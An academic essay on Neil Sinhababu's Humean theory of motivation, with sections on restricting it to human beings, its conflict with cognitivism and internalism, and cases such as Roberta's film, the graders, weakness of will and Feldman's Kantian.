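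Damasio's work on emotion suggests a more demanding role for feeling. At any moment a person could attend to or do countless things, and she has to ignore most of them without considering each one. In a passage that Sinhababu quotes, Damasio proposes that a positive or negative bodily state marks the value of whatever a person is thinking about, and also acts as "a booster for continued working memory and attention". The Neutral father needs something like this. He drops whatever he was doing and attends only to his baby, and nothing in the story explains what makes him do so when he feels no fear.

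Any agent with many goals and limited time probably needs a mechanism that picks out what matters and keeps the agent's attention on it. It is much less clear whether the mechanism must involve feeling. A bodily state could direct attention without the subject noticing it, and Carruthers already allows for unconscious pleasures. To extend an affective Humean theory to every nomologically possible mind, its defender would have to show that under the actual laws nothing could direct attention in this way without being felt. Damasio's proposal is a hypothesis about how human brains direct attention, and a differently built agent might do it another way.

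## Restricting the theory to human beings

A Humean can accept that the Neutral father acts without a desire and still keep the theory, if the theory does not cover creatures like him. Sinhababu restricts the theory in this way, defending it as a truth about the actions human beings perform and all the actions they are "psychologically capable of performing". He says in a footnote that he thinks it is not a necessary truth.

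The words "capable of" make the theory a claim about what human beings could do, as well as what they have done. If some unusual circumstances would lead a person to act from belief alone, the theory is false, even if nobody has ever been in those circumstances and every human action so far has come from a desire. A Humean therefore needs some reason to think that human beings couldn't act from belief alone. Sinhababu appeals to the structure of the brain, which he thinks determines which psychological laws are true of us. If he is right, evidence about how people deliberate can support conclusions about cases that have never arisen, just as engineers can infer from tests on a few steel cables how much other cables of the same make will carry.

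At one point he says the restricted theory is true "as a matter of nomological necessity". He must mean the laws of human psychology, since he doesn't claim that the theory fits every creature the laws of nature allow.

### Angels, Neutrals and the retreat from necessity

The section of Sinhababu's dissertation that explains why he restricts the theory to human beings doesn't mention the Neutrals. When he returns to the point in the next chapter, his example is the Angels, who reason from beliefs to new desires. He concludes that the second Humean thesis, about reasoning, is at best contingent, and so the theory as a whole is too. The Neutrals appear over thirty pages later. He draws his conclusion about desire from people's divided reactions to them, then adds that the theory is not a necessary truth.

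He therefore has two reasons for giving up necessity, one for each thesis. Even a Humean who was sure that Neutrals have desires would still have to explain the Angels. This partly defends him against the charge that he restricted the theory just to avoid one awkward case.

Both reasons, however, depend on connecting desire with feeling. A newborn Angel is already disposed to do whatever she comes to believe is right. Smith could call that disposition a desire to do right, in which case the Angel reasons from a desire. Sinhababu says that she has no such desire because the thought of acting rightly doesn't yet please her. If he dropped the requirement of feeling, neither the Angels nor the Neutrals would be counterexamples to the unrestricted theory, and he would lose his main grounds for thinking that it needs restricting.

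A claim about human beings may also be closer to what Hume intended. Eggers, in *The motivation argument and motivational internalism*, notes that Hume seems to be making empirical observations about psychology when he connects morality with action, whereas his modern followers usually want to make a conceptual point. Hume also called his book a treatise of *human* nature. But he claimed that reason alone can *never* motivate, and argued for this partly from what reason is, so his work gives some support to both sides.

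### Why the restricted theory still matters for ethics

Philosophers argue about the Humean theory largely because it conflicts with two attractive views about moral judgement. One is *cognitivism*, the view that moral judgements are beliefs. It explains why we can reason with them as we do with other beliefs. If arson is wrong, and its being wrong implies that getting your little brother to commit arson is wrong, then getting him to commit arson is wrong. Ordinary logic accounts for this inference if each step expresses a belief. Philosophers who think moral judgements express something that can't be true or false, such as disapproval, have to account for it in some other way.

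*Internalism* is the view that moral judgements can motivate without help from a separate desire. Smith supports it with an example. You have persuaded a man that he should give to famine relief, but when the time comes to hand over the money, he agrees that he should and says you haven't convinced him that he has any reason to. This would be very puzzling, and internalists explain why by saying that judging an action right normally brings some motivation with it. They can allow that depression or weakness of will sometimes interferes, and that the judgement motivates by producing a new desire, but not that the man also needs an independent desire to do what is right.

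Sinhababu sets out the conflict using the formula for the Humean theory given earlier. Let Jx mean that x is a moral judgement, or more strictly the mental state that a moral judgement expresses. Bx, Cx and Rx keep their earlier meanings. There are four premises:

1. ∀x (Jx → Bx). All moral judgements are beliefs.
2. ∀x (Jx → (Cx ∨ Rx)). Every moral judgement can cause action by itself or through reasoning from beliefs.
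3. ∀x (Bx → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx)). No belief can cause action in either way.
4. ∃x Jx. There are moral judgements.

The first three are consistent. All of them would be true of a universe that contained nothing but asteroids, since nobody there would make any moral judgements. The contradiction appears only with the fourth:

5. Ja. By line 4 there is at least one moral judgement, which we can call *a*.
6. Ba. By lines 1 and 5, *a* is a belief.
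7. Ca ∨ Ra. By lines 2 and 5, *a* can cause action in one of the two ways.
8. ¬(Ca ∨ Ra). By lines 3 and 6, *a* can't cause action in either way.

Lines 7 and 8 contradict each other, so at least one of the premises is false.

Now let Hx mean that x is a human being's mental state, and limit every premise to such states:

1. ∀x ((Hx ∧ Jx) → Bx). All human moral judgements are beliefs.
2. ∀x ((Hx ∧ Jx) → (Cx ∨ Rx)). Every human moral judgement can cause action in one of the two ways.
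3. ∀x ((Hx ∧ Bx) → ¬(Cx ∨ Rx)). No human belief can cause action in either way.
4. ∃x (Hx ∧ Jx). Human beings make moral judgements.
5. Ha ∧ Ja. By line 4, we can choose one human moral judgement, *a*.
6. Ba. By lines 1 and 5, *a* is a belief.
7. Ca ∨ Ra. By lines 2 and 5, *a* can cause action in one of the two ways.
8. ¬(Ca ∨ Ra). By lines 3, 5 and 6, *a* can't cause action in either way.

Cognitivism, internalism and the Humean theory are still jointly inconsistent when all three are restricted to human beings. A cognitivist who thinks that all moral judgements are beliefs must think that all human moral judgements are, and an internalist must likewise accept the restricted form of internalism. So neither can object that the Humean has changed the subject by talking only about people.

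The premises conflict only if "can cause action" means the same thing in lines 2 and 3, namely that the state can cause action in the person who has it. An internalist might instead say that the belief that lying is wrong is a kind of belief that can motivate because it motivates Angels, even though it never motivates us. But internalists need the first meaning too. If a man won't give to famine relief, his inaction is no less puzzling when we learn that his judgement would have moved an Angel.

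The premises of the argument about ethics don't mention pleasure or displeasure, so the argument requires less than Sinhababu's full theory. A human being like Quinn's man with the radios would refute the affective theory, but his urge to turn on radios isn't a belief. Line 3 could therefore still be true, and cognitivism and internalism would still conflict with it. The argument does require both Humean theses, however. Smith avoids the contradiction by allowing beliefs to create new desires, which in effect denies line 3.

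Of the four premises, Sinhababu rejects internalism. In his later account, he treats moral judgements as beliefs that typically come from feelings. Guilt makes an action look wrong, and so leads a person to believe it is wrong, much as the experience of yellow leads her to believe a lemon is yellow. When she then avoids the action, her motivation usually comes from the emotional disposition that produced the guilt, not from the belief.

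### Could only other creatures make moral judgements?

A defender of cognitivism and internalism can keep both views by denying that human beings make moral judgements. If the unrestricted forms of cognitivism and internalism are true, and no human belief can motivate, then any moral judgements must be made by some other kind of creature. Sinhababu calls this result "human incapabilism". The unrestricted Humean theory rules this out, because it implies that no creature could make a moral judgement of the kind that cognitivists and internalists describe.

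The escape implausibly implies that people who condemned slavery, or lay awake wondering whether to report a friend, were not making moral judgements. Sinhababu imagines that we might one day meet beings who do make moral judgements, and learn that they, unlike us, are moral agents.

Sinhababu brings out an unwelcome consequence of his view by comparing it with Christine Korsgaard's. Korsgaard, a follower of Kant, doesn't think that animals can make moral judgements. On his reading of her Locke Lectures, this is because animals are motivated more or less as the Humean theory describes, while human beings can generate new motives in a way that is inconsistent with it. If she is right about what moral judgement requires, but the Humean theory is true of us, then we can't make moral judgements either, because we lack that ability. Sinhababu still thinks that people can do a great deal that animals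 can't.

Korsgaard could argue in the opposite direction that human beings plainly make moral judgements and that moral judgement requires non-Humean motives, so the Humean theory is false of human beings. This argument is valid too. Which argument to accept depends on whether we are surer of Korsgaard's account of moral judgement or of the Humean account of human motivation.

The restricted theory has an advantage here, because evidence about people bears on it directly. If a philosopher held that remembering something requires a stored picture of it, and psychologists discovered that brains store no pictures, we would conclude that he was wrong about memory, not that nobody has ever remembered anything. Korsgaard's condition on moral judgement looks similar. If it turned out that people's promises, quarrels and regrets all involved the kind of motivation she attributes to animals, most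 of us would give up the condition. But the comparison supplies no evidence for the Humean theory, so it helps Sinhababu only if other evidence favours that theory.

A Humean might appeal to evolution instead. Human beings share ancestors with other primates, so it would be surprising if we had acquired a wholly new source of motivation. This is a reason to expect some continuity, but only a weak reason to rule out an exception. Human language is new, yet it depends on brains that evolved from those of animals without it. Korsgaard can say that the capacity to reflect on one's motives is new in a comparable way.

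### What the restriction gives up

Many philosophers have wanted the Humean theory to do more than describe human beings. *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* (2022) presents the standard form of the theory as an account of what action is. On this account, an arm's going up is an action because a desire and a belief caused it in the right way. If they hadn't, it would only be something that happened to the person, like a twitch.

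Sinhababu can't accept this as an account of action in general, because he thinks the Neutral father acts without having any desires. Something other than being caused by a desire must therefore make the father's running an action, and it is hard to see why the same thing shouldn't make a human father's running an action too. Desire would then be the means by which human beings act, not part of what action is. Similarly, human beings need lungs to breathe, but fish take in oxygen through gills, so having lungs can't be part of what it is to take in oxygen.

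This is a loss for Davidson's project, though not a serious one for someone interested mainly in moral judgement. It also leaves Sinhababu needing another way to distinguish actions from twitches. He offers part of one in 2018, in discussing people who feel alienated from what drives them. He thinks their behaviour is still intentional action if the motive has all the properties of desire, including the connection with pleasure and displeasure. When the motive lacks those properties, as in some purely compulsive behaviour, he thinks the behaviour is not intentional and not really the person's own.

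This is difficult to combine with his view that the Neutrals act. If a Neutral's behaviour can be action without a connection to feeling, it isn't clear why a compulsive human being's behaviour should need one. He could reply that a compulsion is cut off from the person's other motives, while the Neutral father's concern for his baby fits with everything else he does. This distinction between isolated and integrated motives is reasonable, but a human motive might be well integrated and still involve no feeling.

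The point affects whether the human theory is testable. Suppose we found a woman who planned and carried out a project without the dispositions to feel that Sinhababu requires. If he replied that her work wasn't intentional action, nothing a human being did without those dispositions could count against his theory. His use of "action" would then make the theory trivial, even though his account of desire doesn't. He needs a test for intentional action that doesn't mention feeling, such as whether she chose suitable means and changed them when they failed.

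A Humean who restricts the theory to human beings also gives up an argument about all rational beings. Kant thought that morality binds all of them, and that reason can move them to comply. If no possible agent could be moved by reason alone, his view would be false of every agent. But if the Humean theory covers only human beings, there may be other rational beings who are as Kant describes. The Humean can still say that we aren't among them, but to conclude that the moral law doesn't bind us, he would need a further premise, perhaps that a requirement applies only to those whom reason can move to meet it.

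Sinhababu argues that a theory of what moves people shouldn't depend on what they are rationally required to want. He discusses Ralph Wedgwood's version of the Humean theory, on which all motivation comes ultimately from desires that one is not rationally required to have. Suppose it turned out that rationality requires everyone to desire pleasure. Wedgwood's version would then imply that this desire couldn't be an ultimate source of motivation, which would be strange, since nobody's psychology would have changed.

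Kantians may feel that this misses their concern. In *Reflective Efficacy*, Bagnoli (2018) argues that Sinhababu's criticism of reflective agency rests on several misunderstandings of the Kantian approach. She attributes his difficulties more to his attempt to reduce agency to simpler elements than to his sympathy with Hume, and thinks he can't address the classical problems of rational deliberation and an agent's authority. These problems would remain even if he were right about the causes of action. For example, someone deciding whether to testify against a friend wants to know what to do, and correctly predicting which desire she will act on wouldn't tell her.

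### Is a psychological theory nearly empty?

One critic of the restricted theory distinguishes between a psychological version, which describes the states that in fact move people, and a metaphysical version, which explains what motivation is and why it has to involve desire. The critic argues that the psychological version is false as it stands, and that modifying it enough to make it tenable would leave it with almost no philosophical content. Only the metaphysical version, the critic adds, could do what philosophers want from the Humean theory in moral psychology and ethics.

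Such an argument might start from Sinhababu's own qualifications. He claims only that a person has a *motivational tendency* to do what she believes will get her what she desires, and other tendencies can outweigh it. He warns that this is a technical term, and that someone may have the tendency without feeling motivated at all. The desire must also be *occurrent*, or active at the time, unlike a sleeping man's hopes for an election. He also sets aside interruptions, such as a ninja who decapitates the agent before she has time to try. He admits that the situations to which the theory applies are hard to characterise. A critic might say that this leaves only the claim that people tend to do what they are moved to do unless something prevents them.

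Sinhababu compares these exceptions with those that economists allow. Economists don't abandon a law just because it would give a false prediction if a comet destroyed the earth. The comparison is fair up to a point, but an economist who excused every failed prediction this way would soon lose credibility.

A better reply is that all these qualifications protect only the claim that a desire, together with a suitable belief, *leads to* action. The first Humean thesis is that action *requires* a desire, and only someone who acted without one would threaten it. The woman whom the ninja kills has a desire but doesn't act. A Humean therefore needs far fewer qualifications to defend this thesis than the critic suggests, though he does need an acceptable account of compulsion.

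The psychological theory also seems to bear on philosophy. If no human belief can motivate, either alone or through reasoning from other beliefs, then cognitivism and internalism can't both be true of human moral judgement. Many philosophers hold both views, so they have to deny the theory even when it is restricted to human beings. Still, the critic is right that some of the theory's traditional uses need a stronger claim. A psychological theory can't explain why motivation without desire is impossible, since it leaves open that such motivation is possible.

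Arruda concludes that desires may motivate through features they have only contingently. This conclusion suits a Humean who restricts the theory to human beings better than it suits Smith, because such a Humean can agree that beliefs in other minds might have those features. He needs only to show that human beliefs don't.

### Mele's claim about action-desires

Alfred Mele tries to keep a necessary truth in a broadly Humean view by changing its subject to *action-desires*, which are desires to do something, as opposed to *state-desires*, which are desires that something be the case. He holds that an action-desire by its nature includes some motivation to act, as an intention does. He largely avoids the question whether action requires desire. He sees reasons to think that beliefs can't motivate, but he finally allows that in human beings they might, as a contingent fact. If a belief ever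 includes motivation, it doesn't do so by its nature.

Suppose Nora wants to make tea for a guest and believes she promised to. On Mele's view, her desire couldn't exist without some motivation to make tea. Her belief about the promise might move her too, but another person could have the same belief and be unmoved.

Mele's claim covers every possible mind but allows that human beings sometimes act from belief alone, whereas Sinhababu's restricted theory rules this out for human beings and allows it for others. Mele's claim doesn't lead to the contradiction with cognitivism and internalism, because it doesn't include the premise that no belief can motivate. The Neutrals aren't a counterexample to it either, whether or not they have desires, because it doesn't imply that everyone who acts has a desire.

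The weakness lies in Mele's contrast between state-desires and action-desires. Mele argues that state-desires don't essentially include motivation. A woman may want her team to win, for example, without being motivated to do anything about it. A critic can object that the same argument applies to action-desires. A retired dancer with bad knees may want to dance tonight and have no tendency even to get up from her chair. Mele could reply that the dancer is motivated but knows she can't succeed, or that she merely wishes she could dance. But someone who thinks state-desires do include motivation could say the same about the sports fan. If neither kind of desire essentially includes motivation, Mele has not found a difference between desires and beliefs that matters for motivation.

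Sinhababu doesn't face quite this problem. He also thinks that desires necessarily motivate, but only when the person has in mind a belief about how to get what she wants, and the dancer has no such belief. The claim Sinhababu takes to be necessary is therefore about how a desire combines with a belief, and he applies it to both kinds of desire.

### Restriction is no answer to triviality

Restricting the theory to human beings makes it safer, because it covers fewer minds, but no more informative. Critics who complain that Humeans use "desire" for whatever motivates people would have the same complaint about the restricted theory. It is trivial that all bachelors are unmarried, and just as trivial that all bachelors in Leeds are. Likewise, if "desire" has this broad sense, we don't need to study human beings to learn that their actions involve desires.

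Sinhababu answers the objection with his account of desire as a source of feeling as well as action. He says that if people didn't have the experiences his theory predicts, we would have reason to reject it. He restricts the theory to human beings for a different purpose, to exclude other possible creatures that become counterexamples once "desire" has this richer meaning. He needs both the account and the restriction, which together make the theory empirical.

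A Humean could also make the restricted theory informative without mentioning feeling, by claiming that in human beings the states that motivate are always distinct from beliefs, so that nobody has besires. We could test this claim too, for instance by looking for people who keep their moral convictions but lose all motivation to act on them. The claim would be enough for the argument about cognitivism and internalism if he also showed that human beings can't reason from beliefs alone to new desires. So the triviality objection gives Humeans a reason to say more about desire, but not necessarily to adopt the affective conception.

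In 2008, Sinhababu had little evidence from psychology or neuroscience to support this empirical theory, so he relied on everyday knowledge of how people think and feel. He argued that the Humean theory explains these facts more simply than its rivals because it needs only one kind of motivating state.

*How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?* disputes this. The relevant kind of simplicity is *qualitative*, which means using as few kinds of thing as possible in an explanation. The paper argues that the Humean theory isn't simpler in this sense than theories on which all actions come from beliefs, or from besires. For example, a Humean explains Nora's trip to the kitchen by a belief and a desire, while someone who thinks that all motivation comes from beliefs needs only beliefs. Sinhababu can reply that a theory without desires will have trouble explaining hunger. He may be right,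 but then he is relying on how well his theory explains the facts, and not on simplicity alone.

### Who is psychologically capable of what?

Sinhababu doesn't explain how far "psychologically capable" extends when people's brains differ. Suppose an injury left a man able to plan, choose and act, but unable to feel pleasure or displeasure. Whether his case would refute the affective theory depends on which human beings, and which changes to them, the theory covers.

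On a narrow reading, the theory describes what people with typical brains can do, so the injured man is irrelevant. On a middle reading, it describes what any human being can do with their existing brain, so the man would be a counterexample. On a very wide reading, it also covers anything a human being could do after brain surgery, as long as the patient remained human. This reading would almost defeat the purpose of the restriction. If a surgeon could cut every connection between a person's motives and her feelings while leaving her able to act, she would be a human Neutral, and the theory would be false even if no one ever performed the operation.

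Sinhababu's reply to Strawson lets us test a creature's dispositions by giving it a new belief, but not by rebuilding it. By the same reasoning, we can ask what a woman would do if she learned something new or faced a harder choice, but not what she would do with a different brain. This suggests a restriction that excludes the imaginary surgery but not the injured man, since he is already acting with the brain he has and nobody has to rebuild him to discover what he can do.

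The appeal to brain structure supports the same conclusion. If the structure of a brain determines which psychological laws apply to its owner, an injury that changes the structure might change the laws. Sinhababu can't assume that an injured person's motives work like everyone else's just because that person is human. Nor can he treat the injury as an interruption, like the ninja or the comet. He limits his claims to situations where we are looking for a psychological explanation, and we would certainly look for one if a man with brain damage spent a morning organising his brother's move.

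Sinhababu could still choose the narrow reading, on which the theory describes only typical human beings. His argument against combining cognitivism with internalism would still hold, because people with typical brains make moral judgements, and the contradiction arises for them whatever is true of anyone else. But the theory would no longer cover everything that human beings can do, and he would have to say what makes a brain typical without just defining it as one whose owner never acts without feeling. He also cites research on psychopaths, who have unusual emotional lives, in support of his account of moral judgement, so to be consistent he would have to accept that unusual people can also be evidence against a theory of human moral psychology.

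The middle reading is therefore the most defensible. It lets the Humean disregard creatures on other planets and people after imaginary operations, but a single patient who acted without the capacity for feeling would still refute the theory. A patient's report that he takes no pleasure in what he does would not be enough to show this. His capacity for feeling would have to be missing, not just masked, and his behaviour would have to be flexible enough to count as action by a test that doesn't already require feeling.

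## Evidence from ordinary deliberation

A Humean who restricts the theory to human beings can look for evidence in what people feel while they make up their minds. Sinhababu looks for it in examples that his opponents devised as counterexamples. If an affective desire is motivating someone, she should feel pleasure or displeasure as her prospects change and tend to notice things connected with her goal. A belief about what she ought to do doesn't obviously have these effects. He argues that when people act and also react in these ways, a desire best explains both.

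In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Sinhababu (2018) makes the argument in response to Bagnoli's example of Al, who longs to use up all the energy on his spaceship but holds back. Sinhababu says that people who can hold back like this would also feel bad if they discovered that they had left nothing for the future or for anyone else, a pattern he calls the Hedonic Correlation. A desire that others have enough would explain both the restraint and the bad feeling. He thinks that beliefs have no such systematic connection with feeling unless a desire is present.

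His appeal to simplicity supports the argument, since anti-Humeans generally accept that hunger, thirst and lust are desires, and then add beliefs that motivate without any desire. But an anti-Humean can reply that Al's belief might explain his feelings too, since the thought that he has wronged his crewmates could upset him by itself. To answer this, the Humean has to find feelings that we would expect from a desire but not from a belief.

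### Roberta's film

Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) describes Roberta, who grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of poverty. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the southern United States, who suffer from brown lung disease and low wages, and whose employers use violence to stop them from unionizing. The film shocks and dismays her. In the discussion afterwards somebody suggests a boycott of one of the worst companies, and she decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets.

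Darwall thinks that Roberta's vivid awareness of the workers' suffering moved her without help from any earlier desire. He allows that she may have acquired a new desire to help them. His example therefore challenges the claim that reasoning can't create a desire from beliefs alone, but not the claim that action requires desire. It also isn't an example of action without feeling.

Sinhababu replies that Roberta already had an aversion to other people's suffering. Someone with that aversion would be dismayed to see vivid pictures of suffering and to learn that there is more of it than she had thought. Darwall objects that Roberta needn't have seen the workers' plight as an opportunity to satisfy an old desire to relieve suffering. Sinhababu agrees, but he thinks Darwall has picked the wrong desire. A person who wanted to relieve suffering herself might welcome the chance, as a person who wants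 pizza welcomes the sight of one. Roberta wants people not to suffer, and she would be content if somebody else helped the workers first.

Darwall also asks why, if Roberta had such a desire, she had never looked into how to satisfy it. Sinhababu compares her desire to his own strong desire that his mother not come to harm. Most days he doesn't think about it, because he knows she is healthy and lives in a safe place, but a bad dream about her would bring it to mind.

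The timing of Roberta's feelings matters more than their strength. One of Sinhababu's Angels, who reason their way from beliefs to new desires, would watch the film calmly, conclude that it was right to help, and only then begin to care. Roberta is dismayed while she is still watching. This suggests that she was already averse to others' suffering, but Darwall can reply that she recognised the injustice at once, and that this recognition produced both her dismay and her new desire. Her childhood would be better evidence. If she used to be upset when another child got hurt, she already had the aversion. If she had often seen children hurt without minding, and suffering began to trouble her only when she judged it unjust, Darwall's explanation would look stronger.

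Sinhababu also imagines Pinkerton, a slightly sadistic man who dislikes working-class people. Pinkerton pictures the workers' situation as vividly as Roberta does, and the film makes him want a summer job as one of the management's thugs. So vivid awareness doesn't determine what people want to do. But Sinhababu concedes in a footnote that an anti-Humean may explain the difference with a state other than desire. Perhaps Roberta believes that the workers' suffering gives her a reason to act, and Pinkerton doesn't.

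### Wanting to and having to

Acting from obligation often feels different from acting on a desire. J. G. Schurman (1894) called the feeling of obligation "perfectly simple and unanalyzable", and thought people feel it when they recognise a moral law. John Searle, in *Rationality in Action* (2001), complains that Humeans blur the distinction between what people want to do and what they have to do whether they want to or not.

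Sinhababu accepts that there is a difference, and that merely adding a desire to keep one's promises wouldn't explain it. He imagines a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers the next day. As he sits down to a long night of grading, friends invite him to a party. In one version, the Tempted Grader, he seriously considers going. The party seems exciting and the grading dreary, but he dreads facing his students without their papers. Sinhababu explains these feelings by distinguishing positive desires, which bring delight or disappointment, from aversions, which bring relief or anxiety. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking his promise.

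An anti-Humean could say instead that the teacher's belief about what is right produces the dread. Sinhababu answers with the case of a man who sees bees all around him and moves away. The man feels anxious, and he has no moral belief that would explain his anxiety. A principle of prudence wouldn't explain it either, because a prudent investor who loses the chance to buy some land feels disappointed, not anxious. So both sides need aversions to explain the man's anxiety, and aversions can then explain the teacher's dread without a special moral feeling.

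Suppose the students then write to say they don't need the papers until next week. If the teacher had an aversion to letting them down, he should feel relieved. If he had a positive desire to grade, he should be disappointed. If a belief alone was moving him, he would have no obvious reason to feel anything, since he would just stop believing he had to work that night.

In *Virtue, Desire, and Silencing Reasons*, Sinhababu (2016) makes a similar comparison. A hungry woman is disappointed to learn that the strawberries she was about to buy are fake, while a kind woman is relieved to learn that the injured pedestrian she was about to help is an actor. Otherwise, they respond alike. Both grow impatient when delayed, the hungry woman by a slow queue and the kind woman by a phone that takes too long to start. The sight of ripe fruit strengthens the hungry woman's motivation, and the sound of moaning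 strengthens the kind woman's. Sinhababu thinks these similarities show that kindness, like hunger, works through desire, whereas John McDowell attributes a kind person's grasp of moral reasons to a perceptual capacity that doesn't include desire.

This is good evidence that kind and conscientious people have aversions, but weaker evidence that nothing else moves them. The teacher could have both an aversion to breaking his promise and a belief that motivates him to keep it, just as someone might take a job both for the money and to be near a friend. The Humean will say that the belief is unnecessary. That is reasonable if the aversion was strong enough to keep the teacher at his desk, but we can't infer its strength from his relief.

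### The teacher who doesn't waver

In another version of the story, the Unwavering Grader never weighs the party against his promise. He is disappointed to miss the party and feels little about the grading, yet he stays and grades. Sinhababu gives two reasons why a strong aversion to breaking the promise might cause so little feeling. Breaking an obligation is often too abstract to picture, and a man who knows he is reliable doesn't dwell on what would happen if he failed.

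The same thing happens outside morality. If someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump out of a fourth-storey window, he would refuse without picturing the fall or feeling afraid. If a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders on the same condition, he would have to think about it, and then he would imagine hitting the ground. People can also feel that they have no choice when no obligation is involved. A man with an expensive plane ticket for Thursday may feel that he can't go to a party on Friday.

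McDowell holds that virtue *silences* temptations, so that a brave person facing danger doesn't treat the risk to his life as even an outweighed reason to run away. He thinks Humeans can't explain this. Sinhababu suggests that people don't weigh what they know they won't pursue, and points out that moral considerations can also be silenced. When he ate meat, he knew it caused animals to suffer and that their suffering was bad, but he never weighed this against the taste of sausage. If appetite can silence a moral consideration, silencing doesn't require a special moral capacity.

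However, the Unwavering Grader makes the argument from feeling harder to test. The Humean explains the Tempted Grader's dread by an aversion, and explains the Unwavering Grader's lack of dread by saying that he has an aversion too but doesn't picture its object. An explanation that fits both reactions gets less support from either. To test it, we would have to give the Unwavering Grader an occasion to feel something, as with the woman who pays into a pension, perhaps by having him talk to a student who is counting on his comments. If he still felt nothing, the Humean would have trouble explaining why.

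The discussion notes *Neil Sinhababu* (2017) also question the appeal to simplicity. A theory with few kinds of mental state may need convoluted explanations, and at some point the convolutions may be a greater drawback than an extra kind of state. Sinhababu explains the Unwavering Grader by the aversion, the abstractness of its object, the teacher's confidence in himself and his earlier commitment. He can reply that we need all of these to explain other behaviour anyway.

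### Weakness of will

People sometimes do one thing while judging that they ought to do another, which philosophers call weakness of will or *akrasia*. Searle attributes it to a gap between intention and action. On his view, a person's beliefs, desires and intentions aren't normally enough to cause a rational action, and free will operates in the gap. A man who has resolved to go to bed still finds other options attractive, and he may freely choose one of them.

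Sinhababu objects that this equally describes a man who changes his mind. A weak-willed man keeps his judgement while he acts against it, and that is what needs explaining. In his own example, Sinhababu is watching a *Buffy* rerun at two in the morning before a philosophy workshop. He tells himself he should go to sleep, but watches for another hour. When the alarm goes off at eight, he lies in his warm bed, knowing he will miss the opening session.

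He explains that vivid images increase a desire's effects on feeling most, its power to motivate less, and its control over attention least. The programme is in front of the viewer and the workshop isn't, so his desire to watch controls his behaviour. His calmer desire to attend the workshop still directs his attention when he considers what he ought to do, and so controls his judgement.

The replies of 2018 add a rough calculation. Sinhababu starts with a desire's baseline strength, adds the amplification from vivid images, and multiplies the result by how probable the person thinks it is that acting will get her what she wants:

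motivation = (baseline strength + amplification) × probability

Suppose a man's desire to be rested for a workshop has strength 8, his desire to watch television has strength 5, and he is certain that he can do either. In the afternoon his desire to be rested is stronger, so he plans an early night. At two in the morning the images on the screen add 4 to his desire to watch, raising it to 9, so he stays up. If they add only 1 to that desire's pull on his attention, he will still judge that he ought to go to bed. Sinhababu thinks that only the baseline strengths, 8 and 5, determine what it is rational to do, so on his view staying up is still irrational.

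This explains why weakness of will so often favours bodily comforts and upsets earlier plans. It doesn't obviously cover every case, though Sinhababu thinks it does. Someone who goes on tidying a spreadsheet when she thinks she should leave for a friend's party isn't giving in to anything vivid. The paper *Neil Sinhababu* objects that Sinhababu says too little about what the strength of a desire is, although his account depends on it. If we inferred these strengths from what people end up doing, the calculation would fit any choice they made.

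Feeling does distinguish weakness of will from a change of mind. A man who has decided that the workshop isn't worth attending can enjoy the programme with an easy conscience, while a weak-willed man should feel uneasy whenever he thinks of the morning. Searle can accept this too, because he says that people go on feeling the attraction of options they don't choose. The unease supports the view that the weak-willed man wants to attend the workshop, but it doesn't show that his desires caused him to stay up without any contribution from free will.

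Bagnoli asks about the opposite case, in which someone resists temptation. If desires have nothing but strength, how can Al act on a less intense desire that he considers more important? Sinhababu answers that the desire may only feel less intense. Two weaker desires can also outweigh a stronger one. If Al wants to use up the energy with strength 6, a desire of strength 4 to save some for later and an aversion of strength 3 to depriving others will together hold him back. He can also resist by focusing on his long-term goal, which makes it more vivid. Sinhababu adds that if judgements of importance controlled people's desires, procrastination would be hard to explain.

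### Feldman's Kantian

Roberta, the teacher and the man watching television all have feelings connected with what they do. Fred Feldman describes a follower of Kant who may have no such feelings. This man wants to do his duty for its own sake, not to get to heaven or to enjoy the thought of his own virtue. He often says sincerely, "I get no pleasure from doing this."

Feldman uses this man to argue that someone can have a desire without being disposed to feel pleasure. Smithies uses him to reject the Humean theory, arguing that if he feels neither pleasure at the thought of doing his duty nor displeasure at the thought of violating it, he acts from belief without a desire. Sinhababu has to deny that any human being could be like this to keep his version of the theory.

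As Feldman tells the story, many people are like this. They get no pleasure from visiting a bad-tempered relative, and go because they think they should. But they may still feel dread, guilt or relief, and Smithies himself counts displeasure at the thought of failing as enough for a desire. Suppose the Kantian finds in his coat an urgent letter he promised last week to post for a neighbour. If his stomach turns, he has an aversion to neglecting his duty. If he is relieved to hear that the neighbour sent a copy by email, that is further evidence of the aversion. He would then be like the Unwavering Grader, except that he has had occasion to picture failure.

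Smithies needs a man who would feel none of this. He would see the letter, judge that he must put things right, and calmly set off for his neighbour's house. We can easily imagine such a man, but the story is no evidence that a human being could lack the disposition to feel guilty and still do his duty. Some readers may think they have met him, but a calm manner doesn't show that a man lacks the disposition, and something like depression could be masking it.

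The Humean, though, can't rule him out by arguing that nobody could get through life without emotions, because he may, like Quinn's man with the radios, have an ordinary emotional life apart from this one motive. The best evidence that there is no such person is that conscientious people usually feel guilty when they fail, but this makes it only moderately likely that all of them are disposed to feel guilty.

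Finding that the Kantian felt guilty would answer Smithies, because the man would then have a desire by Smithies's standards, but it wouldn't show that the desire moved him. Herman (2007) describes a Kantian view on which reason provides its own incentive to act morally, and any feeling that accompanies this incentive results from its effect on the will. A defender of this view can therefore expect a dutiful man to feel guilt and relief, and treat these feelings as effects of the motive that reason gave him.

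To choose between these views, we would need cases in which the man has the moral belief without the feeling. Suppose there were periods when he was as sure of his duty as ever but the thought of neglecting it didn't trouble him. If he then began to neglect it, this would suggest that he had depended on the aversion all along. If he carried on as before, the Kantian explanation would look better, unless the Humean could show that he still had the aversion without feeling it.

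### Daydreams, habits and outbursts

Another neo-Humean finds Sinhababu's explanation of Roberta convincing but thinks he goes too far in claiming that how much people enjoy daydreaming about something corresponds to how strongly they are motivated to bring it about. Some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even if they were offered a large bribe and had the ring of Gyges, which in Plato's story makes its wearer invisible. For example, a woman might love to imagine humiliating a colleague in front of the whole office but refuse every chance to do it.

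The Humean can reply that an invisible woman needn't fear getting caught but may still have an aversion to cruelty. On this view, she enjoys the daydream because it leaves out her colleague's misery. If so, she should feel some temptation when a chance comes up, and clearly picturing him in tears should spoil her enjoyment. If neither happens, she seems to enjoy the prospect without any motivation to pursue it. That would weaken the argument from feeling, because pleasure that can occur without motivation is less reliable evidence of what moves people when they do act. It would not be a counterexample to the claim that action requires desire, because she doesn't act.

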